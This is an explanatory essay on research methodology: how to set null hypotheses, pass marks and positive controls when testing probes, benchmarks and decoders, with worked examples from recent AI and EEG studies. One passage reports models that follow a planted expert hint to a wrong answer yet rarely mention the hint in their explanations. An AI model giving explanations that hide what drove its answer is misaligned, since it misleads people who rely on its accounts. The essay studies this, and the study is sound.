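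Accuracy on single puzzles is 0.50 in every case in the table, which suggests using 0.50 as the null. That change is not enough, though, because the spread of scores still depends on how the two answers in a pair are linked. If the probe always switches, the two answers provide only as much evidence as one independent answer. Over 200 pairs, the standard error is then 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all the answers are independent.

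Sion therefore used a sign-flip test, a relative of the permutation test. It works on families of related puzzles.

1. Calculate the probe's accuracy in each family and subtract 0.50.
2. If the probe has no information, exchanging the right and wrong answers would be just as plausible, so a family at +0.10 could equally have been at −0.10. Reverse the sign of each family's result at random and average the results.
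3. Repeat this many times, and find how often the average is at least as high as the real one.

In simulations, the false pass rate was 2.5% for independent answers and 2.2% for answers that always switched, against a target of 2.5%.

The first run gave an accuracy of 0.479, but Sion treated the result as inconclusive because the probe failed a positive control, identifying a state on the chosen path only 40% of the time when the plan required 80%. Sion then collected more puzzles and chose a different layer of the network by its performance on the positive control, without looking at the rejected path. On new families, the probe passed the control with 88.6%. Its accuracy on the rejected path was 0.521 (p = 0.18, 141 families), which is no evidence that it could read that path.

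Under the original rule, the same accuracy could have looked like a strong result, because a probe that always switched and was right on 52.1% of single puzzles would also have been right on both puzzles in 52.1% of pairs, more than twice the supposed chance rate. The 52.1% accuracy is still an exploratory result. Sion decided against a final test because, with 600 families, it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as 2 points.

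Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, corrects a simpler error. He looks for the point in a model's written reasoning after which it usually solves the problem. He cuts the reasoning off at various places, has the model continue four times from each, and requires at least three correct answers. But a model with an even chance of success on each attempt would meet that threshold 31% of the time (5 of 16 possible outcomes).

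If the last place he tested reached three correct continuations out of four, no later place could confirm the result, so Bulut ran four more and required at least six correct out of eight. If each continuation had an even chance of being correct, a set of eight would meet that threshold 14% of the time. The false pass rate is slightly lower, at 12%, because only places that had already reached three out of four got the extra continuations. This is still well above 5%. Requiring seven out of eight would have reduced it to 3.5% but missed more real cases.

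### A bar raised after the results

*AusClinBench* has 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. On 10 July 2026, before running any model, its author, the general practitioner Daniel Epstein, wrote a plan to test whether the leading model's accuracy was above or below 90%. The plan allowed three verdicts and used the whole 95% interval to decide among them. On 7 September, when he already knew the scores of 25 models, Epstein raised the threshold to 95%.

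Epstein's reason for the higher threshold was that one error in ten is too many when a rule decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't depend on any model's score, so he could have made it in July. He also discloses an interest in the result, since he planned to continue the project only if models failed, and the higher threshold made that finding more likely.

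Up to 137 of the questions count towards a model's score. The two bars divide the possible scores as follows.

| Bar | Models fail | Undecided | Models clear the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% | 125 or fewer | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

The leader, GPT-6 Astra Pro, had 126 correct answers when Epstein changed the bar. That was ten more than the highest failing score under the old bar, but only one more than the highest under the new bar. After a later correction, it has 127 (92.7%), with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval includes both bars, 90% and 95%, so the verdict is undecided under either one and the change has not yet affected it.

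The change would affect the verdict for a leader with 117 to 125 or 131 to 135 correct answers. For example, a score of 133 would pass the threshold Epstein set before seeing any results, but would be undecided under the one he set afterwards. In such cases, the original verdict should stand, and the 95% result should be reported as a second analysis.

Neither threshold is based on a measured baseline. Epstein calls 95% his own judgement and notes that nobody has tested clinicians on the questions. A model with 92.7% would be a considerable improvement on unaided recall if doctors working from memory scored 80%, but a step backwards if they scored 98%. Clinicians' scores would show how demanding each threshold is, though they would not settle what error rate is acceptable.

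### Which amendments are legitimate

The date of an amendment matters less than what its author had seen by then.

| Amendment | What the author had seen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sion: from both answers right, with a null of 0.25, to single answers, with a null of 0.50 | Simulations and earlier experiments, but no data from the new puzzles | Removed false passes |
| Epstein: bar raised from 90% to 95% | Scores of 25 models | Made "models fail" easier to reach |
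| Epstein: one answer in the key corrected | Scores of 28 models | Raised the leader's score by one |
| Fafuła: confidence cutoff moved from 0.45 to 0.60 | All the decisions | Allowed a comparison that the original cutoff had not |

Sion's amendment is the clearest case of a legitimate change. The activations the new rule would apply to did not exist yet, so Sion could not have known whether the change would help or hurt the result. Any reader can also repeat the arithmetic behind it. By contrast, when Epstein raised his threshold, he could see which verdict the change would favour.

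An amendment made after the results can still be legitimate if others can check the reason for it without looking at the scores, as they can with Epstein's correction to the *AusClinBench* answer key. The question asked how long a teenager should take preventive medicine after rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 article, but the Australian guideline changed in 2020, so the benchmark had marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule. He rescored every model's stored answer. The correction moved the leading model away from the verdict that would have continued his project, so self-interest is an unlikely motive.

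If an author makes a change after learning the results, and the reason for it is a matter of judgement, the change can only add an exploratory analysis. Fafuła treated the 0.60 cutoff this way and reported the original hypothesis as unconfirmed. He applied the same standard to a list of words expressing doubt, which he had promised to finalise before the run but finished afterwards.

### Registering a formula

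Some automated systems for studying models now fix a null at the start of each test. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes. For each hypothesis, an agent must choose a statistical test and a null rate before writing any queries, and keep both for all later rounds.

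Agents that relied on their own judgement instead of a statistical test had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%, so a large share of the patterns they reported were probably not real. The full method of Madras and colleagues also corrects for the number of hypotheses, and kept the average rate below its 10% target.

However, the agent declares the null rate itself and may get it wrong. Suppose it suspects that a model asks unusually many questions about requests involving money, and declares a null of 20%. If the model asks questions about 35% of all requests, the hypothesis will pass even if money makes no difference. Locking the null prevents the agent from adjusting it to suit the data, but also from correcting a mistake.

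A compromise is to register a formula instead of a number. The researcher decides in advance how to calculate the threshold from the null, then measures the null and applies the formula. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, did this for a model that reads reports of medical trials and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Li wanted to show that these probabilities were accurate, so that, for example, answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time.

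His measure was the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into 15 bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a small error on a finite test, because luck moves the accuracy in each band. Li therefore registered this rule:

limit = the larger of 0.05 and the 95th percentile of the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance.

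In 5,000 simulated tests of 1,218 questions each, the 95th percentile of a perfectly calibrated model's error was 0.0184, below the limit of 0.05. The tested model's error was 0.0168, so it would have passed even with a limit of 0.0184.

The simulated percentile prevents good models from failing small tests by bad luck. Chance error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so with a fixed limit of 0.05, more than one in twenty perfectly calibrated models would have failed a test of fewer than about 165 questions.

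For accuracy, where higher scores are better, a similar formula would set the pass mark at the lowest useful accuracy or the 95th percentile of the null distribution, whichever is larger. This makes passing harder, because a score would have to be both useful in practice and unlikely to occur by chance.

Li registered the rule before any model had answered the test questions. He later extended it to a second model, the one he released. He did this before that model had answered any of the questions, but after seeing an earlier model's results on them. He kept the criteria unchanged and disclosed three design choices that the earlier results had influenced. The second test is therefore less independent of earlier results than the first, but the formula left him little room to adjust the limit.

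A formula can also refer to a baseline. For an earlier experiment on rejected paths, Sion registered that the probe had to beat each of four simpler predictors, with the 95% interval for every difference above zero. Chance was about 2.8%, because the probe had to pick the right state from six in both puzzles of a pair. But one of the simpler predictors, which used seven features of the text and the model's choice, was right on 19.5% of the pairs. The probe was right on 2.0%, so it did not meet the requirement.

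A threshold based on chance would have been about 5% for the 293 pairs. A probe with 10% accuracy would have passed, despite being only about half as accurate as the text features.

### A protocol for an anchored threshold

The researcher who predicted a model's choices in 50 scenarios could set a better pass mark in eight steps.

1. **State the claim and its rivals.** She claims to understand this model better than an uninformed observer does. Her predictions therefore have to beat both the observers and the constant guess.
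2. **Separate calibration from testing.** She writes 900 scenarios, assigns 400 at random to measuring the null, and keeps the other 500 for the test. She does not run the model on the test scenarios yet.
3. **Register the formula.** The pass mark will be the lowest score that a predictor 5 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline would reach at most 5% of the time. The 5 points are the smallest advantage worth paying for in the earlier example of the developer. She also registers how she will classify unclear replies, that she will make one set of predictions, and what each possible score will mean.
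4. **Measure the reference points.** She runs the model on the calibration scenarios, several times each, to estimate the base rate and the noise ceiling. Several uninformed observers predict the same scenarios. She also runs a positive control, in which the model follows a known rule.
5. **Simulate the whole test without knowledge.** She generates predictions from imaginary predictors that know only what the baselines know, including some whose answers are linked across similar scenarios. If they pass more than 5% of the time, she corrects the rule.
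6. **Check the power and lock the mark.** She states how accurate she claims to be, calculates her chance of passing, and adds scenarios if it is too low. Then she records the mark with a date.
7. **Run the test once.** She files her predictions before the model sees the test scenarios.
8. **Report the registered verdict.** She lists every amendment and what she had seen when she made it.

If the constant guess is right in 64% of the calibration scenarios and the observers are right in 70%, the null accuracy is 75% and the pass mark is 392 out of 500. The same formula would give a different pass mark if the best baseline were different.

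| Accuracy of the best baseline | Null accuracy with the 5-point margin | Pass mark out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 69% | 363 (72.6%) |
| 70% | 75% | 392 (78.4%) |
| 80% | 85% | 439 (87.8%) |

Her original 70% would be too low in all three cases. The calculation also shows how large a test she needs. If her true accuracy is 80%, she has an 83% chance of reaching 392 out of 500. With 200 scenarios, the formula would give a mark of 161, which she would reach a little less than half the time. If the noise ceiling turned out to be 78%, she would know before the test that even a perfect predictor would probably fail.

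If she then scores 380, or 76%, she has failed to show the advantage she registered. She can report separately that her score is well above the constant guess's 64%, but she can't replace her claim about the observers with this easier one and call the test a success.

### Does measuring the null first invite tuning?

A critic could reply that a calibration phase gives the researcher several opportunities to adjust the threshold, which a number fixed on the first day does not. She could leave out the best observer, or repeat the calibration until the baseline comes out low.

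Repeated calibration can set the pass mark too low. Suppose the observers' true accuracy is 70%, and the researcher measures it on four separate sets of 50 scenarios and keeps the lowest result, which will average about 63%. Her formula then gives a pass mark of 358 instead of 392, and someone who knows no more than the observers would pass 23% of the time instead of almost never. Larger calibration sets reduce the problem. With 400 scenarios in each, the lowest of four results would average nearly 68%.

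The registration in step 3 removes most of this freedom if it also names the baselines, the sampling method and the number of calibration runs. A colleague with no stake in the result can do the measuring. The researcher also can't infer from the observers' accuracy how well she will do herself, so she can't use it to work out which threshold she can meet. Scoring her own predictions on the calibration scenarios would give her that information, so she should do it only after she has fixed the formula, if at all.

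Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't prevent tuning. A researcher who knows from experience that she is usually right about 75% of the time can register 70% and expect to pass. She can also choose scenarios in which the model nearly always does the same thing, so that even always guessing the most common behaviour would pass. A formula that ties the threshold to the accuracy of that constant guess counteracts this kind of selection, because more predictable scenarios raise the threshold.

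A stricter safeguard is to register an experiment for a model that does not exist yet and run it on the first suitable one released afterwards, since nobody can adjust prompts or scenarios to a model they can't run. The new model's base rate is unknown at registration, so a formula that calculates the threshold from the measured base rate is better than a fixed number. This safeguard works for general methods, such as a way of training probes or writing hypotheses. It would not help the researcher with her 50 scenarios, because her claim is about one particular model that she has already studied.

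## When the measured null is misleading

The pass mark of 392 out of 500 in the protocol above depends on one measurement, the 70% accuracy of the uninformed observers. A researcher who registers a formula doesn't have to defend a round number, but she still has to justify the null she puts into it. If the null is too high, people with real knowledge fail, and if it is too low, people without it pass. The risks are reversed when someone wants to show that a signal is absent, because failing to beat the null then supports the claim.

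### Nulls that almost nothing can beat

Suppose the model carries out the request at once in 49 of the 50 scenarios. The constant guess "acts" scores 49, and a perfect set of predictions scores only one more. If the long-run rate is 98%, the constant guess gets all 50 right in 36% of tests, so even a perfect score is not significant. Such a null is saturated, meaning it is too close to the maximum for any score to be significantly better.

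A null can be saturated on one test and not on another, even for the same model. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the steps that AI agents take when they get the same task in two languages. Its null is the similarity between steps from different tasks, which for Qwen3-8B was 0.314 on one benchmark and 0.947 on another. The study corrects for this null the way Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.93 on the first benchmark and 0.06 on the second. The agents seemed to keep 71–73% of their consistency when the language changed, but the corrected figure was 15–18%. Ignoring the saturated null was misleading because nearly any two sets of steps would have looked alike.

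Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found the opposite problem in a study of how models refuse requests. The study represents a concept as a direction, a pattern across the thousands of numbers in a model's activations. One test measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a direction lies within the space spanned by three directions for moral content. For the null, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that varied in the same way as the model's activations.

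In OLMo-3, 95% of the random directions scored below 0.26, compared with 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B. A direction that scored 0.9 in Qwen would have looked no different from a random one, so the test would have missed a strong relationship. It would have been a mistake to treat that failure as evidence that the two concepts were separate.

The cause was a single dimension that accounted for 59% of the variation in Qwen's activations, compared with 1.4% for the largest dimension in OLMo. Random directions generated to resemble such activations nearly all point along that dimension, so any space that includes part of it will seem to contain them. Similarly, if you compared people by their height in millimetres and their number of children, height would dominate the comparison because of its units.

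The main repair is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation, then recompute both the directions and the null. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on OLMo, which never had the problem, and the verdict did not change. A second repair removes every dimension that holds more than 5% of the variation. The two repairs disagreed in one comparison. The refusal direction scored 0.20 after the first repair and 0.21 after the second, but the control directions scored 0.10 after the first and 0.45 to 0.55 after the second. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that neither repair could be trusted there and that the measurement had to move to another point in the text. This was the right response, because the choice of repair at that stage would have determined the result.

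### Known cases that score below the null

A null well below the maximum can also make a test useless. Reblitz-Richardson took measurements at the last marker in the prompt before OLMo's reply begins, where the model's decision to refuse can be read. The positive control left out one known moral direction at a time and measured how much of it lay in the space built from the others. These directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557.

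A low score for the refusal direction at that point would therefore be uninformative, because the test could not detect moral content even where it was certain to be present. Without the positive control, a researcher could easily have reported that refusal has no moral component.

No single dimension was to blame this time, and standardising barely changed the null (0.52). The activations at that point simply vary in very few ways. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

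PR = (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one of the independent directions in which the activations vary. If 15 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 15. If one direction has all the variance, it is 1. At OLMo's decision point it was 14.7. A random direction in a space of d equally used dimensions typically has about √(3 ÷ d) of its length inside a three-dimensional part of it. With 3,000 dimensions that is 0.03, but with 14.7 it is 0.45, about the same as the known moral directions scored.

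Adjusting the null cannot fix this, so the researcher has to measure at another point, such as the words of the request, or use a different test.

In early sessions, Reblitz-Richardson rejected any measurement point with a participation ratio below 30. This fixed cutoff had the same weakness as a 70% pass mark, because its meaning depended on the sample. The ratio cannot exceed the number of samples minus one. With 64 samples, healthy points had ratios of 22 to 29, so the cutoff rejected them.

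The replacement compares each ratio with three references from the same data. The first is the maximum for that number of samples. The second is the ratio after shuffling each dimension separately, which keeps each dimension's variance but destroys its correlations with the others. The third is the ratio at the words of the request in the same texts. At the decision points, all four models' ratios were only 4% to 8% of the shuffled reference.

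The new rule can also be wrong. It would have rejected the decision point of GPT-OSS-20B, even though the known moral directions scored 0.53 there, above the null of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore accepts or rejects a measurement based on the positive control and uses the ratio as a warning. It is unknown how often the warning is false. The number of faulty measurements that passed these checks is also unknown, because the paper can include only failures that someone noticed.

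### Shuffles that keep structure in place

A shuffle that preserves some structure can produce a null far above chance. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) trained classifiers on scanpaths, the sequences of points that people look at. In one dataset, programmers read two short programs and answered a question about each. A classifier that used only how widely the programmers' gaze spread separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.716 on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5.

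Most answers about one program were right (92 of 133) and most about the other were wrong (106 of 138), so Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers only within each program. The average null score was 0.71, and the real score was not significantly higher (p = 0.38). The classifier had detected which program was on the screen from the different shapes of the two blocks of code. When the comparison was limited to people reading the same program, the classifier's score fell to 0.49.

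If Mozaffari and Nadi had shuffled all the answers together, the null would have centred near 0.5 and the classifier would have seemed to detect comprehension. Their restricted shuffle gave a higher null, which was correct because the layout of the code could also explain the classifier's accuracy. But a restricted shuffle is too strict when the structure it preserves is part of the claim. For example, the earlier shuffle within each type of request would be too strict for a researcher who claims to know which types make the model hesitate.

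### Shuffles that push the null below chance

The same study found a null of 0.41 in a test that distinguished native from non-native readers of English. Here the cause was cross-validation, which trains a classifier on some people and tests it on the rest. If there are ten people, five from each group, and one is held out at a time, the training data always includes four people from the held-out person's group and five from the other. A classifier that has learned only which group is larger in its training data will be wrong all ten times.

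Real classifiers are less extreme, but the bias is in the same direction. It was worst when the test groups had different mixes of native and non-native readers and the researchers ranked scores from different classifiers together. In simulations without any signal, the null averaged 0.43 to 0.44 with this method, and 0.39 when one class was much rarer. Mozaffari and Nadi corrected the bias by giving every test group a similar mix and ranking people only against others in their group. The null then averaged 0.49 to 0.51.

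Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, saw a smaller version of this bias. They tried to use scalp electrodes to identify words that people imagined saying. The shuffled scores averaged almost exactly chance when they trained and tested on different people, but when they trained and tested on the same person, the average in 40 two-way tests was 0.491 instead of 0.500. They warn that p-values from such a null are too small, which makes the test too easy to pass.

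The p-value is still valid if the real labels carry no information and could just as well have been in any of the shuffled orders, because the real score then has the same bias as the shuffled scores. It can mislead when the bias doesn't affect the real labels, for example because the experiment balanced them across sessions and the shuffle did not. A decoder with no predictive ability would then score 0.500 against a null of 0.491, and with enough data that difference could appear significant.

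Comparing a biased score with theoretical chance can hide a real signal. If the measured null is 0.41, a classifier that scores 0.50 may have found a signal, but a researcher who expected 0.50 from guessing would dismiss it.

Adeika and Osuagwu use the binomial threshold and a test across participants to decide whether accuracy is above chance. They use the shuffle only to check that the analysis doesn't create a signal from nothing. This avoids the low null, but the binomial threshold can be too lenient when neighbouring trials resemble each other.

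### Checking that a null is a fair opponent

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) compares two nulls and audits the stricter one. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a certain wrong answer. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the hint still influenced the computation behind the explanation.

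In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the activations identified the hinted option very accurately. Eftekharizadeh erased that direction and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved towards those it would have had with a different hint. The shift was statistically significant, but only 0.28% as large as the shift from changing the hint itself.

For the first null, Eftekharizadeh erased random directions that varied like the model's activations, to test whether disturbing any typical direction would have the same effect. The real direction had a larger effect in all three runs. The second null tested whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect, using new directions fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels. These directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the real direction's effect. The result failed this second test because the rule fixed in advance required the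 share to be reliably below 50%.

A scrambled null could be unfairly easy to beat. The procedure estimates the difference between two options, say A and D, from questions that pair them directly or through a chain, such as A with B and B with D. If scrambling broke these chains, the null directions would be poorly estimated. Eftekharizadeh generated 200 scrambled versions for each division of the data and found that scrambling never broke the chains. The scrambled data were better connected than the real data, a difference Eftekharizadeh reports but does not correct.

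A second audit compared how much each intervention changed the activations. Erasing a direction removes only the activations' component along it, so directions of equal length can cause edits of very different sizes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled directions caused edits 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those from the real direction, so that comparison was fair.

The audit mattered more for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which passed a related test that replaced the hint direction's value instead of erasing it. The edit along the hint direction was about three times as large as the edits along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones. A larger edit could produce a larger effect regardless of what the direction represented. Eftekharizadeh let the pass stand, as the rules required, but reported that the unequal edits prevent a clear interpretation.

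### What a failure to beat the null can show

Eftekharizadeh describes failed results only as "not established", because the hint could influence the explanation by a route the test did not cover. Sion faced the same ambiguity when the probe for rejected paths failed. To conclude more from a failed result, a researcher needs a suitable positive control and a detection floor, which is the smallest effect the test reliably detects.

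*How large an effect would we have seen?* (Adeika and Osuagwu, 2026) shows how a positive control can mislead. Researchers studying imagined speech often check their methods on speech spoken aloud. With 128 scalp electrodes, a decoder identified which of four spoken words a person had said 42% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. With two electrodes beside the lips, accuracy was 74%. In the frequency range where brain activity related to speech movements should appear, it was only 26% to 27%. The control had mostly detected muscle activity, so a method that could not detect brain activity would have passed it. Adeika and Osuagwu admit that for several months they took the result as confirmation.

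They then measured detection floors by adding an artificial signal to real recordings of ten people silently saying the words. They weakened a natural brain rhythm by a known amount, in a pattern that depended on the word. A detection required an average accuracy of at least 30.3%, individual passes for at least eight of the ten people, and a significant group result.

| Size of the added change (microvolts) | Accuracy of a simple decoder based on signal strength | Accuracy of the neural network EEGNet |
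|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 24.3% |
| 0.54 | 57.8% | 24.8% |
| 2.16 | 93.0% | 25.8% |
| 4.31 | 98.1% | 28.8% |

The simple decoder detected a change of 0.54 microvolts, a 10% reduction in the rhythm. EEGNet, a popular network for such recordings, missed a change eight times as large, partly because it averages the signal over time, so the peaks and troughs of a wave largely cancel out. With about eleven times as much training data, from other people, EEGNet detected changes of 2.16 microvolts or more.

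If EEGNet had found nothing in one person's original recordings, that would have been almost no evidence that an effect was absent. The simple decoder's failures are stronger evidence. In their companion study, Adeika and Osuagwu trained this kind of decoder on nine people and tested it on the tenth. It was 25.9% accurate on the silent words. Since it could detect a 10% change under similar conditions, an effect of that kind and size shared across people is unlikely. But it could not detect added changes in wave timing of any size they tried, so such effects remain possible.

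The researcher's own positive control, in which the model follows a known rule, has a similar limitation. It can show that her script works, but not that her test can detect a modest advantage. To find that out, she needs to calculate her chance of passing at different levels of true accuracy. Her chance is 83% if the true accuracy is 80%, as calculated earlier, but only about 11% if the true accuracy is 76%. A failure would therefore be fairly good evidence against an accuracy of 80% but very weak evidence against 76%.

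### Choosing the null that gives the desired answer

Even when every null is sound, researchers can choose among them. The original score of 35 out of 50, for example, was strong evidence against one null and weak evidence against another. A researcher who picks the null after seeing the score can often reach the conclusion she wants without changing the data or the 5% error rate.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) demonstrates this for the claim that language models agree with one another too much. The usual null uses only the models' accuracies. If two models are independent and each is 80% accurate, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²). But suppose both always answer the easy half of the questions correctly, and each has a separate 60% chance of answering each hard question correctly. They will match on all the easy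 questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra 8 percentage points come entirely from differences in difficulty between the questions.

When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the null for 72 models and about 14,000 questions, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This result is inconclusive because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look difficult, and the null will treat the models' shared errors as expected agreement. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. Their excess agreement emerged only as the researchers added other companies' models to the analysis.

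Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null can explain any pattern of agreement. For example, a null with a separate probability for every model on every question reproduces the answers exactly when each probability is set to the appropriate value, 0 or 1. If evaluators always used the strictest possible null, every claim of excess agreement would therefore fail.

Smaller choices in how the null is built also affect the result. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures overlap between the sentences that different readers pick out, compared with a null that swaps each sentence for a comparable one. With a loose definition of "comparable", the excess overlap was 0.317 for models and 0.064 for people. With a tight definition, it was 0.083 for models and 0.015 for people. Under the tight definition, 27.5% of the sentences had no possible replacement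 except themselves, so they could not contribute to any excess, even though this version looks more rigorous. Models overlapped more than people under every setting, and the study's claim rests on that ordering.

### Letting the strictest relevant null decide

The best protection is to name several nulls in advance and state which rival explanation each one represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several for work on neural networks, including randomising all the weights, randomising only one part of the network, and using a partly trained version. Each tests a different explanation, so no single null is suitable for every claim.

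Jo and colleagues recommend choosing nulls by theory, comparing the results across all the reasonable ones, and investigating any disagreement. This shows how the result depends on the null, but a pass mark also needs a rule for when the nulls disagree. A sensible rule is to pass a claim only if it beats every null that represents a relevant rival, meaning one that could produce a good score even if the claim is false. For a researcher who claims to understand one particular model, the constant guess and the uninformed observers are relevant rivals, but a null that already contains part of what she claims to know is not.

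This rule needs no correction for multiple tests. If the claim is false because one of the named rivals is true, she will beat that rival's null at most 5% of the time, however many others she beats. It does reduce power. With five nulls and an 80% chance of beating each, she would beat all five only 33% of the time if the results were independent. In practice the results are positively correlated, so the loss is smaller.

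In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied an even stricter version. Features from a language model had to predict brain recordings better than a simple baseline and better than the best of several controls, including random features and the model's own features shifted in time. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat the baseline, but none met the full requirement. Jia acknowledges that the method gives up sensitivity for results that are easier to interpret.

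Researchers can avoid part of that loss by using separate data to identify the strongest control, then comparing the predictor with that control on the test data. Picking the highest of several noisy control scores on the test data favours lucky scores, so it tends to overstate how good even the best control is.

Jia also checked that the method could produce a pass. An artificial signal passed every stage. For the stage that compares patterns across brain regions, Jia replaced the language model with recordings from a brain. The brain recordings passed on all nine measures in one dataset, where both sets of recordings came from repeated sessions, but on none in another, which compared different people. A language model's failure at that stage is therefore informative only in the first dataset.
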